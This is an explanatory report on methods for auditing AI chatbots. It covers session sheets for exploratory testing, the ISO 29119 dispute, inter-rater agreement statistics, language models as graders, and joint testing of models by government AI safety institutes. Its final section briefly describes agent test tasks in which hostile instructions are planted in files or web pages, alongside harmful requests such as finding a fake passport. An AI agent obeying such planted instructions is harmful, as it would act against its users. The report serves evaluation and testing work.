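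A colleague warned Jonathan Bach that experienced testers would resent the paperwork. Bach agreed that the structure wasn't strictly necessary for good testing, and he recommended it for situations where accountability is especially important. He also found that it created the most work for the manager, who had to hold the debriefings and interpret a growing number of tables. Accountability surely matters in a public agency's audit, but a small audit team may have nobody free to do the manager's job.

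### Experiments with exploratory and scripted testers

Session records are worthwhile only if exploratory testing is worth keeping. Three experiments compared exploratory testing with testing from test cases, which are written scripts of inputs, steps and expected results. All three used jEdit, a free text editor, to which the researchers had added defects.

*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes two experiments in which every student tested one set of features with test cases and another set without. Itkonen and colleagues ran the first in 2007 with 79 software engineering students, and Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated it with 51 students from a later year. The 2007 students wrote their test cases beforehand and had 90 minutes for each session. The later students worked on their own over several weeks, with no time limit.

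*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) included 24 professionals and 46 students, split equally between an exploratory group and a test-case group. Everyone had 90 minutes in total, so the test-case group had to both write and run its test cases in that time.

| | 2007 experiment | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
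|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per tester, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per tester, test cases | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| Hours per tester, exploratory | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Hours per tester, test cases | 8.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference in defects found was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.088 and p = 0.093), and each experiment favored a different method. The difference in time was large, with the later students spending an average of 14 hours writing test cases and about five running them. In the third experiment, the exploratory testers found more than four times as many defects, and a larger share of their defects took a combination of two or more inputs to trigger (35% against 21%).

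The time allowed for writing test cases probably explains much of this pattern. Testers who could prepare their cases in advance did about as well as the exploratory testers, while those who had to prepare them quickly did badly. So the third result is mainly evidence about scripts written under severe time pressure. All three experiments also measured the first use of a script, when the effort per use is highest. A benchmark author may spend weeks writing questions that other people then run on fifty systems. Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence on how exploratory testing performs when a team needs to repeat tests exactly.

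The experiments also produced conflicting results on false alarms, meaning reports that were duplicates, incomprehensible or about defects that didn't exist. The 2007 students made about twice as many with test cases as without, and the later students averaged 2.90 with test cases and 1.84 without. Both differences were statistically significant. Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference, but their numbers are inconsistent. They report 27 false alarms from exploratory testers in total, but 35 from the students among them and 9 from the professionals, which makes 44. They also count 64 genuine defects for the test-case group in the text and 62 in the tables. Neither discrepancy threatens the main result.

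In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, the software tester Michael Bolton criticizes the 2007 paper for treating exploratory testing as a technique rather than an approach. The two later experiments largely avoid that problem. In each, both groups could use the same techniques, such as trying values at the edge of what the program allows, but differed in whether they wrote the tests down first.

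The repeat experiment suggests that Teams A and B may not find the same things. The 51 students together found 46 different defects. The average student found 5.47 in one set of features and 6.06 in the other, about 11.5 in total, or a quarter of what the class found. The proportion is nearly the same when exploratory testing and test cases are counted separately. Writing the tests down first evidently didn't make any one student's search more complete, presumably because they each wrote their own. Two competent testers with identical instructions could easily submit quite different lists, and most of the defects missing from either list would still be real.

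None of the experimenters compared exploratory testers who kept session sheets with others who didn't, so the case for the sheets rests on practitioners' reports. Testers do seem to need some help with keeping records. The students told Itkonen and Mäntylä that logging their work was one of the main difficulties of exploratory testing. Afzal and colleagues gave their exploratory group a charter and a logging form, and its members produced about 40 lines of text and screenshots each, compared with 50 in the test-case group. But the exploratory testers mostly recorded a brief aim, the steps that reproduced each defect and the error message, so a reader would learn little from their logs about the tests that found no defects.

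### The dispute over ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

A standards body could require session records if they are useful, but software testers fought over a related standard in 2014. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and two partner bodies had published the first three parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, which covered software testing concepts, processes and documentation. A petition to stop the standard gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to the tester's blog rymdkratta (2014). InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) attributes the hostility to the standard's prescriptive nature and its exclusion of "context-driven" testing, which holds that good practice depends on the project.

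Cem Kaner, a leading figure in that school, argued in *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* that standards are political and sometimes legal documents, and that a court or regulator will find it easier to treat other methods as improper when there is a standard to refer to. A consultant whose client released faulty software could then face a malpractice claim for departing from the standard, even if the departure was sensible.

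Bolton also raised a practical objection on the DevelopSense blog that nobody had shown that the standard improved testing, and he reported that the head of the working group had admitted this. Colleagues counted more than 100 points at which an organisation claiming compliance had to state whether it would follow the standard or deviate from it. Bolton feared that organisations would aim for compliance instead of finding out whether their products might harm someone. James Bach (2014), in *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, argued that the profession had no real consensus for a standard to express.

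Defenders replied that the opponents were attacking something the standard didn't contain. Reid (2013), a presentation by the head of the working group, described standards as guidelines that are compulsory only if a person or organisation makes them so. The official summary from IEC (2013), one of the partner bodies, stated that the part on processes supported "scripted and unscripted testing". A draft of the documentation part from ISO allowed for "tailored" as well as full conformance. TechWell's *ISO 29119* (2014) observed that, at a suggested $200 for each of five planned parts, most people had not read the documents, including people who had signed the petition.

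In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, Andrew Banks, a member of the British panel that followed the work, pointed out that the standard replaced older ones that had never been mandatory. Banks saw no conflict between documentation and testing, since any formal test needs a specification, test cases and recorded results, and thought the critics should have worked through their national standards bodies. But Banks also wrote that a formal testing environment is no place for experiment and unconventional methods. The critics feared that people would interpret the standard much like this, whatever its text allowed.

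The two sides also argued about who stood to gain. Reid replied to the petition that the seven editors came from a government department, a charity, a university and three consultancies, and that one was semi-retired. Bolton looked them up for DevelopSense and concluded that six of the group's nine core members appeared to have ties to consultancies. The editor from the charity had just left a firm that sold services related to the standard. People who know testing well enough to write about it often work for testing firms, so these ties don't prove that anyone wrote the standard for profit. But they give outsiders a reason to want evidence that the procedure works, and neither side had much.

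Kaner's argument that a voluntary standard can still become the yardstick in a lawsuit seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what the standard requires. The petition still failed. BSI, the British standards body, later described the part on processes as widely used in industry and published a revised edition of the part on concepts, *Software and systems engineering* (2022). AI auditors may well face the same argument, since Reid's profile on the course website Udemy lists him as a current co-convener of ISO's joint working group on testing AI.

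James Bach, who helped invent the session sheet, opposed the standard, so one can favour good records while objecting to a prescribed process. With a session sheet, testers choose the next test themselves and only have to describe it afterwards. Bolton's complaint about overhead applies to sheets too, though, and an AI version should include only the fields that somebody will need.

### A session sheet for an AI audit

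Jonathan Bach listed the accidental use of an old CD among the risks in his map program. Anyone could at least check which CD was in the drive. A company can change its chatbot overnight without telling anyone, so an AI session sheet needs several fields to pin down what the tester was talking to:

- **Model identifier:** the exact version of the model, since one brand name can cover several versions.
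- **System prompt:** the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. Changing them can change the answers while the model stays the same.
- **Sampling settings:** the controls on how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. The best known is temperature, and a higher temperature gives more varied answers to the same question.
- **Tools:** whatever the model can use besides its own text, such as web search. Encarnación and colleagues found that search alone could change how accurate the answers were.
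- **Access level:** whether the tester used the public website, the programming interface or something that only the developer can normally see.

Team A uses the public website and can see almost none of this. It should write "not visible" in those fields, because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

The sheet also needs the codebook version in use during the session, so readers know which rule the tester was applying. It should point to full transcripts of every conversation, even those in which nothing went wrong. The transcripts should include the tester's own messages, since something said early in a conversation can affect a later answer. The Bach brothers' testers kept documentation short because writing it took time away from testing, but AI auditors can use a program to save each chatbot conversation and fill in the times automatically.

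The last addition is a list of abandoned leads, the odd things that a tester noticed but didn't pursue. On the original sheet these might appear in the notes or under "Outlook" in the debriefing, where they are easy to miss. They should have their own heading because readers of the final report will otherwise assume that anything it doesn't mention was fine.

Team A might complete the sheet as follows for the session in which it first asked about savings. The tester is a software specialist playing a user who lives in a state with no limit on savings.

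| Part of the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | A-03, day 2, started 10:05, 90 minutes |
| Tester | Tester 2; no experience of benefits work |
| Charter | Find out what the chatbot tells people with savings about qualifying for SNAP. Not amended. |
| Access level | Public website, not logged in |
| Model identifier | Not visible; asked the company, no reply yet |
| System prompt | Not visible |
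| Sampling settings | Not visible |
| Tools | Unknown; no answer cited a web page |
| Codebook | Version 1: an answer fails if it contains a false statement about benefits |
| Task breakdown | Testing 55%, investigating problems 30%, set-up 15% |
| Charter/opportunity | 80% / 20% |
| Evidence | 20 full transcripts, numbered 1 to 20 and saved automatically |
| Notes | 1–10: same question about $10,000 in the bank, each in a new conversation. 11–16: the question reworded. 17–20: off charter, whether students qualify. |
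| Problems | Transcript 14 gives the wrong figure for the federal limit. Fails version 1. Seen once in 16 savings conversations. |
| Issues | 12 of the 16 give the correct federal limit and don't mention that states can drop it. Passes version 1. Should it, if the user would qualify and may now not apply? Ask the caseworker. |
| Abandoned leads | Transcript 9 gives a telephone number for a county office; not checked, off charter. Answers in 17–20 not checked against the rules; ran out of time. |
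| Debriefing | Team lead, same afternoon, 15 minutes. Past and results: as above. Obstacles: tester unsure of state rules. Outlook: caseworker to read 1–16; new charter on students. Feelings: tester uneasy about passing the 12. |

The unease in the last row is worth recording because the tester applied version 1 correctly and still thought the result was wrong. This helps explain to later readers why the team changed its criteria.

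A program could check much of this sheet by confirming that the time shares add up to 100, that all 20 transcripts exist, that their times fall within the session, and that version 1 was in force that day. Checking whether 12 is the right count requires reading the transcripts, so a second person should do it.

### What a second team could check

If the agency gives Team B the completed sheet, the transcripts and both versions of the codebook, Team B can reproduce part of the audit. It can count the 12 answers and look up the federal limit to confirm the error in transcript 14. It can also regrade all 16 savings conversations under the broader version 2. If it agrees with Team A's reading, 13 of the 16 will fail instead of one.

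Team B can also check the order of events. The question about true but misleading answers appears on a sheet from day 2, before anyone wrote version 2 or knew how it would affect the failure rate. If Team A couldn't alter the sheet afterwards, this is decent evidence that it changed its rule for the reason it gave.

The sheet also explains part of the conflict between the two reports. Team B found that the chatbot invents telephone numbers, and Team A's report didn't mention them. The abandoned leads show that Team A saw a telephone number but never checked it, so the omission isn't evidence against Team B's finding.

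Team B can't estimate from this sheet how often the chatbot misleads the public. The sheet lists 13 failures in 16 conversations (81%), but ten of those conversations began with the same question, and the tester chose the others to follow it up. To estimate a rate, Team B would need a random sample like the one Team A drew in its confirmatory phase.

Team B also can't be sure it is testing the same chatbot. In Team A's first ten conversations, two answers mentioned that states can drop the limit. If the true chance of such an answer is 20%, Team B could easily get one on a single try and conclude that Team A was wrong. Three in a row would happen by luck less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), so getting that result would almost rule out luck. But Team B still couldn't tell whether the company had updated the model, rewritten the system prompt or changed something else, because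 Team A had to write "not visible" in the fields for that information.

Team B has to take some of the sheet on trust. The time shares are one person's estimates. Automatic saving makes it harder to drop an inconvenient conversation, but a tester could have held other conversations in a different browser, and only the company's logs would show them. The list of abandoned leads contains only what the tester noticed, and this tester knew little about benefits. A caseworker who reads the transcripts might well find faults that the tester missed. But the caseworker would learn nothing about missed payments, the topic Team B started with, because nobody in this session asked about them.

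## When two people judge the same output

Team A settled its first disagreement, over the savings answers, by writing a clearer rule. But two people can still grade the same transcript differently under the same rule. Social scientists meet this problem when they study interviews, field notes and documents. They have ways to measure how closely two readers agree, and they have long argued about when agreement is worth measuring.

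### How researchers code text

Social scientists call this work coding. A coder reads a passage and attaches a short label, or code, such as "gave up after a phone call". Some researchers develop their codes while reading and others fix them beforehand, but many combine the two. They read part of the material, draft a codebook, code the same sample separately, compare labels and rewrite the definitions that led to disagreements. When they agree well enough, they can divide the remaining material between them.

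Teams also have to decide how much text gets one label. If a chatbot gives four good answers and one bad one in a single conversation, a team that grades each answer records a 20% failure rate, while a team that grades whole conversations records 100%.

Coders learn little from comparing their labels unless they worked independently. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching page, says that coders who build a codebook by discussing cases can't measure their agreement on those same cases. They need to set aside a fresh batch and each code it alone.

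### Two cases of 90% agreement

Suppose Team A's caseworker and its software tester each grade the same 100 transcripts and give the same grade to 90. They could expect to agree on about 82 even if each failed ten transcripts picked at random, without reading any. Both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

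kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The table shows two ways of reaching 90% agreement.

| | Failures rare | Failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the caseworker says fail | 5 | 5 |
| Only the tester says fail | 5 | 5 |
| Neither says fail | 85 | 45 |
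| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first case, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In the second, it is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. When failures are rare, two coders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they disagree on the hard cases, so 90% agreement is only slightly better than the 82% expected by chance.

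The effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were passes and just one was a rejection. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between passes and rejections, kappa rose to 0.77.

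Some statisticians regard the low figure as a defect in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that Cohen's formula treats coders as if they were always guessing, so two experts who pass most cases because most deserve to pass get no credit for their expertise. One adjusted version of kappa, twice the observed agreement minus 1, gives 0.80 for both columns of the table.

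For an audit, though, the low figure is a useful warning. The audit will report the failures, and in the first column the caseworker and the tester agreed on only five of the 15 transcripts that either of them failed. Suppose instead that each failed five transcripts, with none in common. They would still agree on 90 out of 100, and the adjusted figure would still be 0.80, but ordinary kappa would fall to −0.05.

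The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each category. Agreement on failures is twice the number of outputs that both coders marked as failures, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. It is 50% in the first column and 90% in the second.

Readers also need to know how the team scored ambiguous cases. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), people checked a language model's grades and could mark a case "ambiguous", which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. The paper reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. In the first column, the caseworker failed five transcripts that the tester passed. If the tester had marked those five "ambiguous" instead, counting them as agreement would have raised kappa from 0.44 to 0.77.

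Kappa in this form needs two coders who have both graded everything. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more coders and with missing grades, so it would suit four auditors who had each graded an overlapping share of the transcripts. It can also weight disagreements by how far apart the grades are, so that "harmless" against "severe" counts for more than "minor" against "severe". Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two coders and pass-or-fail grades, it is nearly the same as kappa. For the two columns, alpha is 0.45 and 0.80.

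Good agreement has no natural threshold. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, note that the inventors of the most popular scale, on which 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 "substantial", called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff customarily requires an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. McDonald and colleagues suggest registering a target in advance. But a target of 0.80 is much harder to meet when failures are rare. If about a tenth of the transcripts fail, the coders can disagree on at most three in 100, compared with ten if half fail.

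For the same reason, a higher kappa in one audit doesn't prove that its coders were more careful. A kappa calculated on Team A's exploratory transcripts, which overrepresent failures, could easily be higher than the same coders' kappa on ordinary helpline questions.

### Agreement on the wrong rule

McDonald and colleagues distinguish reliability, which means getting the same answer each time, from validity, which means getting the correct one. Under version 1 of Team A's codebook, two coders could have passed the misleading savings answers every time and achieved a perfect kappa. Their agreement could not have revealed the fault, which was in the rule itself.

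Trying to raise agreement can make a codebook worse. Coders will disagree about whether an answer would discourage an eligible person from applying, but almost never about whether it contains the word "state". Replacing the first criterion with the second would improve kappa, but a chatbot could then pass by saying only "check your state's website".

Poor agreement often points to a badly written rule. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), coders classifying the failures of AI agents began with kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that three experts needed five rounds of labelling and revision to reach 0.85 on a sample of 50 agent records. If they used the same records in every round, some of that improvement came from remembering earlier discussions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* included a better check,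 in which a new coder trained on separate material and then labelled 280 items without seeing anyone else's labels.

### The case against measuring agreement

Many qualitative researchers don't measure agreement. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 papers from two conferences on how people use computers and found that 139 described some effort to reach agreement, but only 32 reported a statistical measure of it. Ten of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook reported a measure, but none of the 13 ethnographic papers did.

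McDonald and colleagues defend much of this variety. They think measuring agreement makes little sense when codes are a step toward an idea rather than the final result, or when one researcher has unique experience of the setting. It can do harm when the research is meant to bring out a marginal point of view, because seeking consensus may remove that view.

Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, object more strongly, on behalf of reflexive thematic analysis, their own method for analyzing patterns of meaning in text. They call demonstrations of coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" in such work. In their view, researchers create themes by interpreting the data, with their own backgrounds as a resource, rather than finding themes that any competent person could pick out. Two readers may agree simply because they had the same training.

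In *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients in Jordan, one researcher led the coding, and a second read six early transcripts to offer other interpretations rather than to check the first researcher's labels. The team used differences between the two readings to reconsider its assumptions and did not calculate an agreement statistic.

Part of this objection applies to AI audits. The caseworker's criticism of the savings answers was an interpretation that depended on knowing how claimants behave. If the team had kept only the findings that two independent coders agreed on, it might have lost its best one.

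A finding used against a company has to be open to challenge. If Team A reports that the chatbot fails a third of helpline questions, the state agency may refuse to buy it, and the company is entitled to ask whether another grader would have reached the same figure. The caseworker's perspective is a resource, but telling the company so gives it nothing to check or dispute.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Braun and Clarke ask readers to judge each method on its own terms and don't apply their standard to all qualitative work. They also describe a family of codebook methods suited to applied research, with its teams and deadlines. McDonald and colleagues see a strong argument for measuring agreement when findings depend on counts. In Team A's audit, that means measuring it for the 150 fresh answers but not for the early exploration.

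A company can challenge an individual finding without a measure of agreement between graders, as long as it has the transcript, the criterion and the auditor's reasons. Such a measure is more useful when there are 150 grades, because the company can't reasonably dispute them one at a time.

Researchers can also publish a coefficient merely because it is expected. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 publications that cited the 2019 review. They found researchers combining interpretive aims with expectations about coding and agreement from a different tradition, and they warn against "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". They recommend that researchers instead explain how they reached their understanding.

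### Mistakes and differences of experience

Suppose Team A's two graders, the caseworker and the tester, mark the 150 helpline answers separately before settling on a total. Both fail 44 answers, only the caseworker fails another 12, only the tester fails another three, and neither fails the remaining 91. They agree on 90% of the answers, and kappa is 0.78.

They then exchange written reasons for the 15 disagreements. In nine cases, one of them realizes they missed a sentence or misremembered the rule, and changes their grade. Seven of the nine become agreed failures and two become agreed passes, which gives the total of 51 that the team reported.

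The other six disagreements remain. In each, the chatbot gave the federal savings limit and told the user to ring the state office to confirm it. The tester passes these answers because nobody who followed the advice would lose anything. The caseworker fails them because, in their experience, many people give up at this point. Neither has made a mistake. They disagree about whether the chatbot is responsible for what people are likely to do, or only for what would happen if they followed its advice.

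The team can report that both graders count 51 outputs as failures and that only the caseworker counts another six, which gives a failure rate of 34% to 38%. Having a team leader settle those six cases would give a single figure, but it would hide a policy question that the state agency should answer.

Exchanging reasons is a decent way to distinguish mistakes from differences in values or experience, because people usually correct a mistake once they see it, though a tester may defer to a caseworker out of politeness. The direction of the disagreements also helps. Careless mistakes should make each grader the harsher one about equally often, so a split of 12 to 3 suggests that one grader is stricter.

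This difference barely changes kappa. In the earlier case with rare failures, suppose all ten disagreements were transcripts that only the caseworker marked as failures. The caseworker would report a failure rate of 15% and the tester 5%, but kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46.

Some disagreements result from categories that are too fine. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people coded how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether the chatbot explicitly apologised, but 0.54 on what happened to its original claim, for which they had four options. A team can merge categories like these if it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

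Kappa also depends on who the coders are. Two software testers would probably have passed all six disputed answers, which would have raised kappa. Hiring coders who think alike is an easy way to get a higher kappa, but in this audit it would have excluded the only person who knew what claimants do after reading such an answer.

### Lincoln and Guba's alternative

In 1985 Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four criteria for judging the trustworthiness of qualitative research. UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a summary of their scheme, pairs each with a criterion from quantitative research. The last column of the table applies Lincoln and Guba's four criteria to AI audits.

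| Criterion | Quantitative counterpart | What an AI auditor would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Internal validity | The finding survives contrary cases and a sceptical colleague's questions. |
| Transferability | External validity | Readers have enough detail to judge whether it applies to their own users. |
| Dependability | Reliability | An outsider can follow the process and finds it sound. |
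| Confirmability | Objectivity | The conclusions come from the transcripts and not from what the auditors wanted. |

Lincoln and Guba's most useful tool for auditors is the audit trail, the evidence, decisions and reasons that a team keeps so that an outsider can follow how it reached its conclusions. They adopted a list of six kinds of record, which Team A could fill as follows:

- **Raw data:** full transcripts.
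- **Reduced data:** grades, summaries and working guesses.
- **Synthesis:** the draft findings and the final report.
- **Process notes:** session sheets and the reasons for changing criteria.
- **Intentions:** the charter, and what the auditors expected to find.
- **Development of instruments:** trial questions and early codebooks.

An outside reviewer then examines the process and checks that the evidence supports the findings. The reviewer doesn't have to interpret every answer as Team A did, and could think the caseworker too strict but still confirm that the team applied its stated rule and reported the six disputed cases honestly. This part of Lincoln and Guba's scheme transfers best to AI audits because software can save all the raw material, though the reviewer sees only the questions that the team thought to ask.

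Teams can easily forget to record what they expect to find. EdTech Books quotes Guba and Lincoln's later advice that credibility suffers if researchers find only what they expected. Team A could spend ten minutes on the first morning writing down which faults it expects. If its final report lists the same faults and no others, the reviewer should ask how hard the team looked for others.

### Contrary cases

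Researchers can also test a finding by searching for cases that contradict it. Team A's session on savings produced 13 misleading or false answers and three good ones. Two of the good answers came from wording that had usually produced bad ones, so they may be luck. If the third came when the tester named a state, the team could ask 20 more questions that each name a state. If 18 of the answers are good, the team should narrow its claim to say the chatbot mostly misleads savers who don't say where they live.

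The narrower finding is fairer to the company and makes clear what to fix. A team can also find contrary cases faster in an AI audit than in most social research, because it can generate new conversations within minutes instead of waiting for another interview.

The member check, another of Lincoln and Guba's techniques, doesn't work well for AI audits. In a member check, an interviewer asks respondents afterwards whether the account of what they said is right. If Team A asks the chatbot whether it meant to discourage savers, the reply will be another output, which can't confirm the team's reading. A better equivalent would be to show the six disputed answers to people who have claimed benefits and ask what they would have done next.

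### Stopping when nothing new appears

Qualitative researchers often stop collecting material when further interviews add nothing new, a point they call saturation. Lincoln and Guba's scheme includes saturation, but Braun and Clarke criticise its use in interpretive work like their own. If meaning comes partly from the reader, a new reader might always find more.

Team A plans to freeze its codebook after 50 transcripts in a row without a change. This saturation rule is a reasonable way to decide when to stop revising, but meeting it is weak evidence that the chatbot has no other faults. Even if the team drew those 50 transcripts at random, a fault that affects 2% of conversations would appear in none of them about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

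Exploratory conversations are even weaker evidence, because a tester who keeps asking about savings will eventually stop learning anything new, even if they haven't tested other topics. An update to the chatbot can also introduce new faults after the team stops testing. The team should therefore report which topics it had exhausted and on what dates.

### Language models as coders

An audit can easily produce more transcripts than its staff have time to read. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses language models to label 10,000 conversations. It notes that reviewing even one transcript properly can take so much research that a person often needs AI help.

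Models agree closely with people on plain questions. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two people checked 60 medical dialogues for whether an AI agent had asked a particular question about eye redness. They agreed on all 60, and a model matched them on 59. On harder judgements, people agree less with each other and with models. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa for whether a response broke a given rule was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and a model. For the four-way code in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the corresponding figures were 0.54 and 0.52.

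The models in these three studies agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but where agreement between people is only 0.54, matching it doesn't make a grade dependable. Agreement can also vary within one study. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts check a model's labels, and kappa between the model and the majority of the experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four stages of failure. The researchers chose the sample so that both labels appeared for every stage, which is sensible for finding errors but can make failures more common in the sample than in the full set, and so raise kappa.

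Agreement with people may also be the wrong test. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply a 72-code codebook to 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI service. A message could have several codes, so the researchers measured overlap as the number of codes both coders used divided by the number that either used. Overlap averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models did worse by the usual standard of agreement with people.

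An education expert who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing whether people or models had produced them. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, and chose the person's codes in 51.5% of them. Chance could easily explain that difference from an even split. For one code, about skills in reading and writing English, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' disputed uses but 30% of the people's. The human coders had agreed fairly well with each other on that code, apparently because they all applied it too narrowly.

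This is good evidence that human consensus can be mistaken, but not that the models were right about any particular code. There was only one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different one might have sided with the human coders. The results for individual codes also typically rest on about 18 disputed cases.

Which model did the coding mattered more than whether a model or a person did it. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 in 59% of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. The first difference from an even split could be chance, but the second probably isn't. Models also did badly on codes that required inferring an unstated purpose. For one such code, about adapting support to students' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the people's disputed uses and 27% of the models'.

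This is a concern for Team A, whose main criterion depends on what a user would do after reading an answer. A model could probably be trusted to find every answer that gives the federal limit without mentioning state rules, but a caseworker would still need to judge which of them would discourage people.

Team A also can't replace its second grader by running the model twice, because a model can make the same mistake both times. When Liu and colleagues repeated the coding with four of their models, kappa between the two runs was at least 0.87. Different models aren't fully independent either, since their codes overlapped more with each other's than with people's. Even when all five models assigned a code, the human coders had also assigned it only 63% of the time.

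Some researchers object on principle to using models for part of this work. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) write on behalf of 419 researchers who hold that reflexive analysis requires a human with a standpoint of their own. They also object on social and environmental grounds. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares many of these concerns but rejects a complete ban, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from work in which people remain in charge.

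The argument about standpoint is a weak objection to using a model to apply a frozen rule to 10,000 transcripts. It is a stronger objection in the exploratory phase, when someone has to notice that a correct answer could still harm a claimant. Even for counting, Team A should have people grade a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing the model's grades, and publish the four counts comparing people with the model separately from those comparing people with each other. The sample has to include transcripts that the model passed, because people who check only the ones it failed will catch its false alarms but none of the failures it missed.

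## When several institutes run the same fixed test

Team A's two graders read the same 150 answers. A second team would normally have to collect its own answers first, which gives the teams more ways to differ. Scripted tests show how much teams can differ even without exploration, because every team starts from the same questions and answer key. Government institutes that test advanced AI have run three joint exercises since 2024, mainly to compare their methods.

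### One model and a school mathematics test

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on several tests including GSM8K, a public set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their experts also met every week. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the GSM8K scores still differed, with the US institute measuring 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%.

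The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and to output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A correct solution scores nothing if the limit cuts the model off before it gives the answer, or if the program looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the repair, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes came from the way Singapore had tested it.

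Working alone, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its 89.9%, a plausible score. The comparison exposed the fault, but comparisons can only expose faults that the teams don't share. If all three institutes had cut the model off too early, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have looked for a fault. Debugging until the results match also carries some risk, because the team with the odd score gets the most scrutiny. Here the repair was justified regardless of its effect on the score. The UK result remained 1.6 points below the American one, a gap larger than the stated margins of error. The UK's choice of worked examples may explain it.

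### A difference that nobody could repair

The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the passage doesn't always contain the answer, so a model can fail by inventing one. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
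| UK | None | Basic, no written reasoning | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic, no written reasoning | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with written reasoning | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time tuning its prompt to this test, which is reasonable for measuring the most that the model can do. A plainer prompt is probably better for measuring what an ordinary user will get. Sharing code could not have corrected 73.3 to 82.7, because neither figure was a mistake. The institutes could only record what they had done, though they also considered reporting a range of scores across different prompts. Even with full records, nobody can tell how much of the American lead came from the instructions and how much from the written reasoning, because the prompt changed both.

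One way to tell an error from a choice is to ask whether the team still defends the difference after seeing it. Suppose Team B's software saves only the first 200 words of each answer and loses a closing sentence about state rules. Team B would fix that. But if Team A asks about savings in one short question, while Team B first describes the household and names the state, both can defend their choice, so they need to publish their questions.

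### Agents in nine languages

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, which plan and use tools as well as answering questions. The network published its first results in July 2025, and the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another on cybersecurity.

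Singapore's strand had 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, all with simulated tools. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but the agent had to read a file or web page that contained a hostile instruction. The rest were innocent requests that were easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password. Depending on the language, a larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, and a smaller, open one passed 14% to 35%.

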